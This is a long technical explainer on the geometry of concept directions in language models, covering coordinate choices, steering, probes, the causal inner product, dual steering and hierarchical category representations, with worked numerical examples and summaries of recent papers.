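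The right angle between the two queries depends on the choice of weights, and many other choices compute the same function, so a researcher couldn't conclude from the angle that the queries represent unrelated concepts. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. This rotation rules out some choices of Λ, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining ones can still change angles.

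The residual stream stays the same throughout, because the change affects only matrices inside the head.

### Facts by order of mention

A researcher has to choose a token as well as a layer. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, looked at the last token of a prompt that lists some facts and then asks about one of them, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Bob eat?" Zhou found that in the later middle layers, the activation at that token mainly represents "the second fact" rather than Bob.

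The hypothesis is that the activation h is roughly a sum:

h = c + a_p + ε

Here c depends on the context, a_p is an "address" for the fact in position p, and ε is a small error. The addresses are the same in every context. If you change the question from the first fact to the second, c cancels and the activation changes by about a₂ − a₁, whichever people and foods are in the context. Zhou estimated this difference by averaging over many lists.

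The estimated vector carried over well to new names. Its average cosine with the change for those names was 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the vector for the same change of question pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. If the activation had represented the named person, reversing the facts should have left the direction unchanged.

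Zhou then used the vectors to steer the models on lists of four facts. If a list begins with "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the vector from fact one to fact two should make the model answer a question about Petra with "amaranth". Across all pairs of positions, Qwen gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma in 53.9% and Llama in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced that answer.

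The position is that of the fact, rather than of the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, activations for such questions were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

This holds only at certain layers. Early layers represent the person named in the question, later ones the position of the fact, and the last ones the answer itself. The change can be abrupt: in one set of tests on Gemma, the steering vector worked in 44.3% of cases at block 22 and in none at block 23. Zhou also copied the whole activation from a run on a different list. When this was done at block 23, the model began its reply with the first token of the other list's answer 67% of the time, so the activation there carried the answer and not just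 its position.

If Bob always came second in the training lists, a probe for "the question is about Bob" could instead be detecting "the question is about the second fact". The evidence is strongest for simple lists. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, steering worked in 44.5% of cases for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

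Even at a fixed layer and token, the same statement can move from one side of a direction to the other as a conversation goes on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this for factuality in Gemma 3 27B.

In one experiment, a model was given yes-or-no questions, each paired with both possible answers in turn, and a linear probe was trained on the activations at the "Yes" or "No" token to predict whether the answer was factual. After a prompt that announced "opposite day" and included a few examples of reversed answers, a simple probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have learned which answer was expected in the context, which is usually the true one.

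Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to work whether or not the model was expected to reverse its answers. They then inserted two conversations that the model hadn't written. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

The new probe still rated true answers as more factual for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, but its ratings reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The model's accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, and on questions about chakras from 77.8% to 0%.

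The direction itself seems to have stayed in place, since it still worked for general questions, while particular statements crossed from one side to the other. The direction may therefore represent a concept linearly, but that concept can't simply be truth. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When a script had two AIs argue for and against their own consciousness, the ratings switched each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories, which the model could treat as fiction, had much less effect.

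The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted through the later layers, so choosing another layer wouldn't have solved the problem. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 3 12B and nearly absent in Gemma 3 4B, so larger models may be more affected. In separate steering experiments, the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

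The study covers only a few conversations and doesn't establish that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers. Its findings are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a lie detector, because a lie detector would be most useful in long and unusual conversations.

### New meanings during a chain of reasoning

Context can also make representations more useful. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. They gave it block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, so that "attack" might mean "pick up". The model solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names but 35% of those with one set of replacement names.

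The researchers used 15 sets of names and excluded one from this analysis because the model recognized the original puzzle. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the activations for each action's name and subtracted the average over all actions. If the model learns that "attack" means "pick up" in the puzzle, the vector for "attack" should become more like the vectors for the names that mean "pick up" in the other sets. The cosine similarities between these vectors rose and leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. Vectors for different actions stayed less similar.

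To test whether the change helps, the researchers mixed vectors from late in successful solutions into activations early in other attempts. From layer 20 onward, this improved accuracy more than mixing in random vectors did, and vectors averaged over many sets of names worked best. The gains reached about 10 percentage points for some sets of names but were smaller on average. In early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the words' ordinary meanings.

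The model that QwQ-32B was built from showed a similar change when given the same chains of reasoning, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on training for reasoning. The study covers only one reasoning model and one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that a direction for "attack" found in ordinary text may not reliably show what the word represents several thousand tokens into a puzzle.

### A privileged set of directions

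*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes the J-space, a small part of a model's representations that has an outsized effect on what the model can report and reason about.

The method starts with a small change to an activation at layer ℓ. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the last layer is the original change multiplied by a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts, and over the positions in each text, to get one matrix J_ℓ for each layer. Every token y in the vocabulary then has a direction at that layer:

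v_y = J_ℓᵀγ(y)

A large dot product between an activation and v_y means that, on average across contexts, the activation pushes the model toward outputting y now or later. The J-space contains every sum of positive multiples of a few v_y directions, usually no more than 25.

The J-space isn't a subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points. If you have three arrows in a plane and may use only one at a time, the points you can reach form three rays, and the sum of two points on different rays usually lies on none of them. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions together may span the whole space. The J-space is small because you can combine only a limited number of them at once.

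The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. To see what this part does, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They computed a vector for each concept and split it into a J-space part, with 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept's J-space part for another's put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

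That result partly follows from the method, which chose the directions for their effect on output words. A more informative test uses prompts that require an intermediate step the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also built vectors for such unspoken concepts without using the J-space, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, as before. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainders. Swapping the remainders worked 6% of the time when the researchers stopped the swap from affecting the J-space in later layers.

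Reporting and some kinds of reasoning depend on the J-space, but other abilities don't seem to. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model was working on a Spanish passage made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A probe could therefore read a concept accurately from the 90% of the variance outside the J-space and still give a direction that has little effect when used to steer the model's answers.

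The J-space is also limited to a range of layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the highest-scoring words make little sense. In the last few layers, they are mostly predictions of the next token. The researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence containing "crookedly". At the token "ook", the top word in a range of earlier layers was "orange", but in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. This supports the idea that the last layers are a poor place to look for many concepts because they mostly represent the next token. However, the basic method covers only concepts with one-token names, and the experiments used Claude models.

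### Carrying a direction to another layer

A direction does not always keep its meaning from one layer to the next, even though every layer adds to the same residual stream. The logit lens, an older method, assumes that it does when it applies the unembedding vectors directly to earlier activations. It agrees closely with the Jacobian method in the last several layers but becomes less reliable in earlier ones. In a more extreme case, Zhou's steering vector for Gemma stopped working between two neighboring blocks.

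Yao and colleagues say that moving a direction between two places requires an explicit map, even if the vectors at both places have the same number of entries. The averaged Jacobian J_ℓ is one such map. It takes a displacement v at layer ℓ to J_ℓv at the last layer, and its transpose takes a probe w at the last layer to J_ℓᵀw at layer ℓ. The last-layer gender probe γ(queen) − γ(king) therefore becomes J_ℓᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) at layer ℓ, which is the difference between the J-space directions for the two words.

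J_ℓ gives only a linear approximation of how the log-odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the activation at layer ℓ, because the later layers are non-linear and J_ℓ is an average over many texts. The approximation could be bad for an unusual text. If all the later layers together computed a linear function, the log-odds would be exactly linear in that activation, and this part of the last-layer theory would extend to the middle layers.

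The directions v_y are also probes, but the Anthropic researchers add them to activations as if they were displacements. Using a probe as a displacement depends on the choice of inner product. It worked fairly well in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the unspoken step gave the intended answer in 70% of 50 prompts. Anyone who uses a direction at another layer or in another model would have to test it again there.

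## How should angles between concept directions be measured?

In the four-word example, the word direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.71, which makes the two concepts look closely related. In the new coordinates used earlier, which leave every output probability unchanged, gender is still (1, 0) but language is (0, 1), so the cosine is 0.

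Training on output probabilities therefore doesn't determine the angles between a model's vectors. Park and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines to reflect meaning, so anyone who uses them needs a justification.

Other common measurements have the same problem to different degrees. Yao and colleagues sort them by the same three groups of coordinate changes, and consider a claim stronger if it holds under more of these changes.

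| Measurement | Any invertible change | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions that centered activations fill; overlap of two subspaces | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Cosines between directions; main directions of variance; nearest neighbors | Changes | Survives | Survives |
| Lengths and distances; size of a steering vector; reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder | Changes | Changes | Survives |

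Canonical correlation analysis, a way to compare the activations of two networks, gives the same result after any invertible change of coordinates. A popular variant called SVCCA loses this advantage because it first discards the directions with little variance, and which directions those are depends on the coordinates.

### An inner product built from concepts

An inner product takes two vectors and returns a number, from which lengths and angles follow. It always has the form:

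⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

Here M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix.

Park and colleagues proposed that two concepts should have directions at right angles if they can vary independently, in which case they are called causally separable. A causal inner product is one for which ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable, where γ_W and γ_Z are the concepts' directions. The definition does not specify the angle between other pairs, such as English⇒French and English⇒Russian.

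This might look like an arbitrary preference for right angles, but it has a useful consequence. Under a causal inner product, M converts the probe for a concept into its steering vector:

λ_W = Mγ_W

A steering vector must have a positive dot product with its own probe and a zero dot product with the probe for every separable concept. The dot product of Mγ_W with γ_W is ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩, which is positive for any inner product. Its dot product with γ_Z, the probe for a separable concept Z, is ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩, which is zero by definition. With enough separable concepts, only one direction meets both conditions, so Mγ_W must point in the same direction as the steering vector.

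You can also use M to change coordinates, by multiplying the word vectors by M^½ (the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is M) and the context embeddings by its inverse. Each concept's probe and steering vector are then the same vector, and the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product.

### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Finding M directly from the definition would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoided this by assuming that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when W and Z are causally separable. For example, if you draw a token at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Every token counts equally, so it doesn't matter if most French text is about men.

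Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The assumption then says that λ_WᵀΣλ_Z = 0. Replacing each λ with Mγ gives:

γ_WᵀMΣMγ_Z = 0

If M is Σ⁻¹, the left side simplifies to γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, so the equation becomes the definition of a causal inner product. Park and colleagues used this M in their experiments.

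For the four words, the calculation gives:

Σ = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]

Σ⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives (4, −4). The dot product of this with the language direction (1, 1) is 0, so the two concepts are now orthogonal. (4, −4) is also a multiple of (1, −1), the steering vector for gender, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the steering direction without using the language direction.

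Σ⁻¹ isn't the only matrix that makes the concepts orthogonal. A symmetric matrix of size d has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d concepts orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d free parameters, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them.

These choices affect every angle except the right angles between separable concepts. In the example, the matrix [[4, −4], [−4, 5]] also makes gender and language orthogonal, but the angle between the gender direction and the diagonal from "king" to "reine" is 45 degrees with the first matrix and about 27 degrees with this one. So the cosine between two partly related concepts depends on a choice that nobody has justified.

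The inverse covariance does solve the original problem with coordinates. If you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix, Σ changes too, and γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z stays the same. But this value depends on the vocabulary, since adding thousands of Russian tokens would change Σ. Researchers still use this version, for example to compare languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

### What happened in LLaMA-2

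Park and colleagues computed this inner product between all pairs of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The main exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as the ten involving verb forms and the four language pairs. Capitalization was also related to every language pair except French–Spanish. They suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, whereas German capitalizes all nouns.

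They also plotted λ_W·γ against λ_Z·γ for all 32,000 tokens and found no correlation when the concepts were separable. When M is Σ⁻¹, the covariance of those two quantities equals the inner product of the two concepts, so the plot repeats the same result and isn't independent support for the assumption.

Surprisingly, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 nearly orthogonal. It did worse on word frequency, which had high cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines didn't reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still worked. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, which may explain the difference.

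Training could give ordinary angles some meaning even though the output probabilities don't. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts connect texts to next words. It proves that, under certain conditions, a word difference for one concept is orthogonal to a context difference for an unrelated concept. If each concept also has the same direction in the word and context spaces, the two concepts' word directions are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. The paper argues that gradient descent pushes the two spaces toward this kind of match.

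But in their simulations with enough dimensions, concepts ended up nearly orthogonal whether or not they were related, so an ordinary right angle did not show that two concepts were independent.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives another argument for orthogonality in the ordinary Euclidean sense. If changing one concept in an image must not affect the output of another concept's probe, that probe has to be orthogonal to the displacement the change causes in the embedding. In the paper's setting, each concept's displacement is also a multiple of its own probe, so the displacements are orthogonal to one another. A model must meet this condition to generalize to new combinations of concepts, but real models may not meet it.

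### Would any directions look orthogonal?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles may have nothing to do with concepts. Their first reason is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016, so roughly 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle.

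Their second reason is that the change of coordinates can itself make concept directions perpendicular. Multiplying the word vectors by Σ^(−½), known as whitening, gives them the same variance in every direction. In the four-word example, the words are the corners of a parallelogram, and whitening turns any parallelogram into a square. If the sides are u and v, then Σ is (uuᵀ + vvᵀ)/4, and uᵀΣ⁻¹v is 0 whatever u and v are.

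Whitening would make the sides perpendicular even if the corners were labelled "king", "trombone", "Tuesday" and "if", so the right angle in the example is not evidence about gender and language. The parallelogram itself is informative, because it means that "queen" minus "king" equals "reine" minus "roi".

With enough dimensions, whitening can make differences between token vectors orthogonal even if the vectors don't form a parallelogram. If the vectors of six tokens, a to f, don't all fit in a space of fewer than five dimensions, whitening puts them at equal distances from one another. This makes b − a orthogonal to d − c, whatever the tokens mean. Golechha and colleagues show this with six such tokens and invented categories, such as "bleggs" and "rubes". Most language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't do this exactly, but Golechha and colleagues argue that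 it often comes close.

Golechha and colleagues also ran experiments on Gemma-2B, using the code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues extended the causal inner product to categories and hierarchies. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but found them orthogonal. They also found the same kind of right angles in categories of about 100 unrelated objects each as in real categories, and again in animal categories when they replaced the trained word vectors with random numbers.

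The result for joy and sadness is the least damaging of the three. In the 2024 framework, opposites are the two ends of one concept, so the direction for sad⇒joyful is the opposite of the direction for joyful⇒sad. The framework doesn't require separate vectors for joy and sadness to be opposites. The result for random word vectors is harder to answer, because a pattern that appears without training isn't evidence of what a model has learned. Lee and colleagues also consider the original claims about orthogonality weakened.

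Whitening doesn't explain why pairs for the same concept are parallel. Whitening unrelated vectors tends to make the differences between separate pairs orthogonal. Yet under the causal inner product, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point in similar directions, as do the pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2.

The larger values between related concepts aren't what you would expect from random directions either, although shared words may account for some of them. English⇒French and French⇒German both involve French words. If "king", "roi" and "König" had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine between "roi" minus "king" and "König" minus "roi" would be −0.5, even if the model had learned nothing about languages. Word overlap could also explain why English⇒French was nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, since the two have no language in common. It is a less obvious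 explanation for the pattern in capitalization.

The right angles can also be useful without being evidence of learning. Adding cΣ⁻¹γ_W to a context vector changes the log-odds between two words by c times the causal inner product of γ_W with the difference between the words' vectors. If that inner product is close to zero for any reason, the odds hardly change. The causal inner product is therefore better justified as a way to turn probes into steering vectors than as a test of whether a model treats two concepts as separate.

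### Measuring distance by what the model does

Another way around the choice of coordinates is to compare vectors by their effects. Yao and colleagues do this for the keys in an attention head. Some programs save memory by discarding keys that have a high cosine similarity to others, but those cosines depend on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys as:

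d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂)

Here Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that occur, so d² is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. For the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), the squared distance between the keys (2, 1) and (0, 0) is 5. If you triple the first entry of every query and divide the first entry of every key by three, the squared distance is still 5.

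In their 2026 paper on softmax, Park and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's whole output. They also criticize their own earlier tests, which measured log-odds within pairs of words. Suppose a model considers only three possible next words after "He is my". The table shows three ways to reverse the odds of "father" against "mother" from 6:1 to 1:6.

| Change | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
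| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Raise the score of "mother" by 3.58 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Lower the score of "father" by 3.58 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Raise "mother" and lower "father" by 1.79 each | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A test based on log-odds can't tell the three changes apart, but only the last leaves "friend" alone.

The 2026 paper therefore compares contexts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output distributions:

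D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same, and large when Q gives little probability to words that are likely under P. It depends only on probabilities, so changes of coordinates don't affect it. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ, so the divergence isn't an ordinary distance.

Each context embedding λ can also be described by its dual coordinate φ(λ), the average of all the word vectors weighted by their probabilities after that context. In the four-word example, the embedding (0, 0) gives every word a probability of 0.25, so φ is (1, 0.5), the center of the parallelogram.

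There are now two kinds of straight line between two contexts. Suppose an image model assigns these probabilities to three pictures:

| Context | Black dog | White dog | Black-and-white dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a black dog" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "a white dog" | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Halfway between the embeddings λ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Halfway between the dual coordinates φ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

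Averaging the embeddings multiplies the two probabilities for each picture, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to one. A picture then needs a reasonable probability under both captions to do well. This works like "and", and it favors the black-and-white dog. Averaging the dual coordinates averages the probabilities themselves, so a picture can do well by fitting either caption, which works like "or". (In a real model, no embedding may produce that exact average, and the method then gives the closest distribution available.)

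The numbers here are invented, but Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in CLIP. The black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway between the embeddings than at either end. At the midpoint between a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", a language model gave more probability to words that fit both, such as "the".

### Dual steering

The usual way to steer with a probe β is to add it to the context embedding, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering. This treats a probe as a displacement. Dual steering adds the probe to the dual coordinate instead:

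φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

This avoids the mismatch, because φ is an average of word vectors and a probe belongs to the same space as differences between word vectors. In the four-word example, the second entry of φ is the probability of a French word, and the first is that probability plus the probability of a female word. Adding 0.3 times the gender probe moves φ from (1, 0.5) to (1.3, 0.5), which raises the probability of a female word from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the probability of a French word at 0.5.

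The theorem behind the method assumes that the probe gives the exact probability of the concept for every possible embedding. Under this assumption, for a chosen probe reading c, dual steering reaches the embedding with that reading whose output distribution P_λ has the smallest divergence D(P_λ₀‖P_λ) from the original, if such an embedding exists.

The proof uses small moves v that leave the probe's reading unchanged, so β·v = 0. Such a move changes the divergence at a rate of (φ(λ) − φ(λ₀))·v. At the minimum, this rate must be zero for every such v. The change in φ is therefore orthogonal to everything orthogonal to β, so it is a multiple of β.

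The second half of the theorem is that the same embedding disturbs other concepts as little as possible. This needs the further assumption that the concept divides the probability of every word pair in the same proportion. If "mother" gets 10% of the combined probability of "father" and "mother", then "aunt" must get 10% of the combined probability of "uncle" and "aunt". Real texts often break this rule, as the earlier chess example does for "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail, but say the two methods behave differently even without it.

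For small steps, dual steering resembles the causal inner product. The displacement Δλ that moves φ by εβ satisfies:

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities in the current context. If every token were equally probable, this would be Σ, and Δλ would be εΣ⁻¹β, which is the 2024 steering vector when β is the word direction. Dual steering therefore uses a conversion that depends on the next-token probabilities, instead of the same conversion in every context.

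Park and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B with concepts such as English⇒French and the change from "maintain" to "maintains". They used Claude to help compile more than 300 word pairs. They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, with concepts such as cat⇒dog and carrot⇒broccoli. They steered until the target concept's probability reached 0.9999. As they steered, they measured the total probability of the word or image pairs, the KL divergence for everything except the target concept, and changes in the ranking of the outputs.

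Both methods changed the target concept, but dual steering had smaller side effects on all three measures. After a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", Euclidean steering toward third-person verbs moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". For the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering toward dogs temporarily ranked a picture of a cat and a dog together first.

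Euclidean steering did much better when the researchers added the average difference between context embeddings for the two values of the concept. It then kept the total probability of the pairs fairly constant for several concepts, although the ranking of other words could still change. The improvement makes sense because a difference between embeddings is already a displacement. Much of dual steering's advantage may therefore come from not using a probe as one.

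In practice, dual steering also reintroduces some of the dependence on coordinates that it was meant to remove. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains almost no variation between male and female words, and the equation for Δλ may have no solution. Park and colleagues fix this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. That matrix represents the ordinary dot product, so the path depends on the coordinates, especially when the model is confident about the next word.

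The method also requires the model to compute its output probabilities directly from the vectors being steered, so it applies to the last layer of a language model. Most steering is done in the middle layers, whose geometry Park and colleagues leave to future work.

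## When does a concept need more than one direction?

A concept with two values, such as male and female, needs only one arrow, from one value to the other. "Animal" has more than two values, including dogs, eagles and trout, and a single arrow can't lead from dogs to both eagles and trout. Such a concept may still have a simple flat shape.

On a sheet of paper, the arrow u = (1, 0) points right and the arrow w = (0, 1) points up. The points au + bw form different shapes depending on which values of a and b you allow.

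| Shape | Allowed values | Drawing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | a positive, b = 0 | A line that starts at the origin and runs right forever | Male⇒female |
| Subspace | Any a and b | The whole sheet | A city's latitude and longitude |
| Cone | Neither is negative | The upper right quarter of the sheet | Refusing a request |
| Affine subspace | a + b = 1 | The endless diagonal line through the tips of both arrows | Animals, spread around an average animal |
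| Simplex | a + b = 1, neither is negative | The part of that diagonal between the two tips | Mammal or bird |

A third arrow, pointing out of the paper, turns the simplex into a triangle. An affine subspace is a subspace moved away from the origin, like a ceiling parallel to the floor. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on "concept cones" that found refusal involves several directions.

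### A feature with a length

The directions that Park and colleagues defined in 2024 are rays, since doubling a gender vector gives another gender vector. Their definitions also relied on pairs of words, and "animal" has no such pair. Their later paper on categories and hierarchies therefore defines the feature "is an animal" by the set of tokens it applies to, such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger".

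A vector represents the animal feature if adding it to any context embedding makes an animal word more probable without affecting causally separable concepts, such as language, or the relative probabilities of different animals, such as mammals and birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", adding the vector would also favor dogs over cats.

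Moving all the word vectors by the same amount doesn't change any probability, so you can choose an origin that gives every non-animal word a dot product of zero with the animal vector. All the animal words are then the same distance from the origin along the animal vector's direction, and Park and colleagues use this distance as the vector's length.

Suppose every mammal word is at (2, 2), every bird word is at (2, −2) and every other word is at (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is (2, 0). Adding it to a context embedding raises the score of every mammal and bird by 4 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The vector for "mammal" is (2, 2). Adding it instead raises the score of every mammal by 8 and leaves the scores of birds unchanged.

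Once features have lengths, you can subtract one from another. "Bird" minus "mammal" is (0, −4), which represents the contrast mammal⇒bird. Trained models won't meet these conditions exactly, but Park and colleagues expect the dot products to stay close enough to the two ideal values to separate words for animals from other words.

### Triangles and right angles

A category with several values is represented by the shape whose corners are the vectors for those values, so {mammal, bird, fish} is a triangle. In *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) show that this shape is a simplex if, for every way of dividing the probability among the values, some context embedding produces that division. The condition would fail if a fish word lay exactly halfway between a mammal word and a bird word. The fish word's score would always be the average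 of the other two, so no context could make it more probable than both.

The paper also predicts how the levels of a hierarchy fit together. One concept is subordinate to another if all its words fall under a single value of the other. Dog⇒cat is subordinate to "is a mammal", but dog⇒eagle isn't subordinate to mammal⇒bird, because "dog" and "eagle" fall under different values. If all the vectors exist, the theorem makes these pairs orthogonal:

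- v_animal and v_mammal − v_animal
- v_animal and v_bird − v_mammal
- v_animal − v_plant and v_bird − v_mammal
- v_animal − v_organism and v_mammal − v_animal

The first of these follows if the vector for "mammal" is the average of the vectors for mammal words. Every mammal is an animal, so each of those vectors has a dot product with v_animal equal to the squared length of v_animal. Their average has the same dot product, and subtracting v_animal from the average makes the dot product zero. In the example, "mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 2), which is at right angles to v_animal, (2, 0).

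Park and colleagues expect the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" to overlap heavily, which may make them hard for a sparse autoencoder to separate. A dictionary that instead contained "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would be just as easy to interpret, and its directions would be more distinct.

### What they found in WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words and measured how far the remaining words lay along it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, held-out words also scored close to 0. A vector estimated from some animals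 therefore applies to other animals too. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

Random words are an easy comparison, because most of them aren't animals. The theorem also requires "eagle" to score 0 on the mammal vector, and this test doesn't show whether it does. A score of 0 seems unlikely, because Park and colleagues found substantial cosines between the vectors for closely related concepts, which they attribute to a shared parent. In the exact example above, by contrast, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are at right angles.

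They also added the vector for a contrast between two broad concepts to context embeddings. This should change the odds between those two concepts, but not the odds between two narrower concepts under the same broad concept. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
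|---|---|---|---|
| Plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the prediction well, but under the theory the odds between any mammal word and any reptile word should stay the same. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a particular pair often change by a factor of three or more. This is still small compared with the change from plants to animals, which averages a factor of about 170.

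### Do random groups show the same pattern?

The right angles between levels are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues found that the cosine between a parent's vector and "child minus parent" was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha and colleagues, shows that a made-up hierarchy involving "bleggs" can give the same result.

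Suppose that the tokens a, b and c have orthogonal vectors of length one, as whitening tends to produce. Call all three "bleggs" and call a on its own a "lant". The lant vector is then a, and the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. The blegg vector's dot product with a and its squared length are both 1/3, so it is orthogonal to the lant vector minus the blegg vector. The calculation assumes nothing about the two concepts except that every lant is a blegg. Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors, for which this orthogonality fails, but the average has the length that the theory requires.

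Simplices are even weaker evidence. Three random points almost always form a triangle, and in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, a random point has almost no chance of falling inside the shape formed by a few others. It is therefore unsurprising that {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} form the corners of a simplex. Golechha and colleagues also found simplices for categories of unrelated objects, and for animals when the word vectors were untrained.

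Park and colleagues included two controls for this kind of problem. They replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine was far from zero. But as Lee and colleagues point out in their survey, this would happen with any unrelated vectors. If the child c is orthogonal to a random vector r, the dot product of c − r with r is minus the squared length of r. If c and r have equal length, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71, whatever the words mean.

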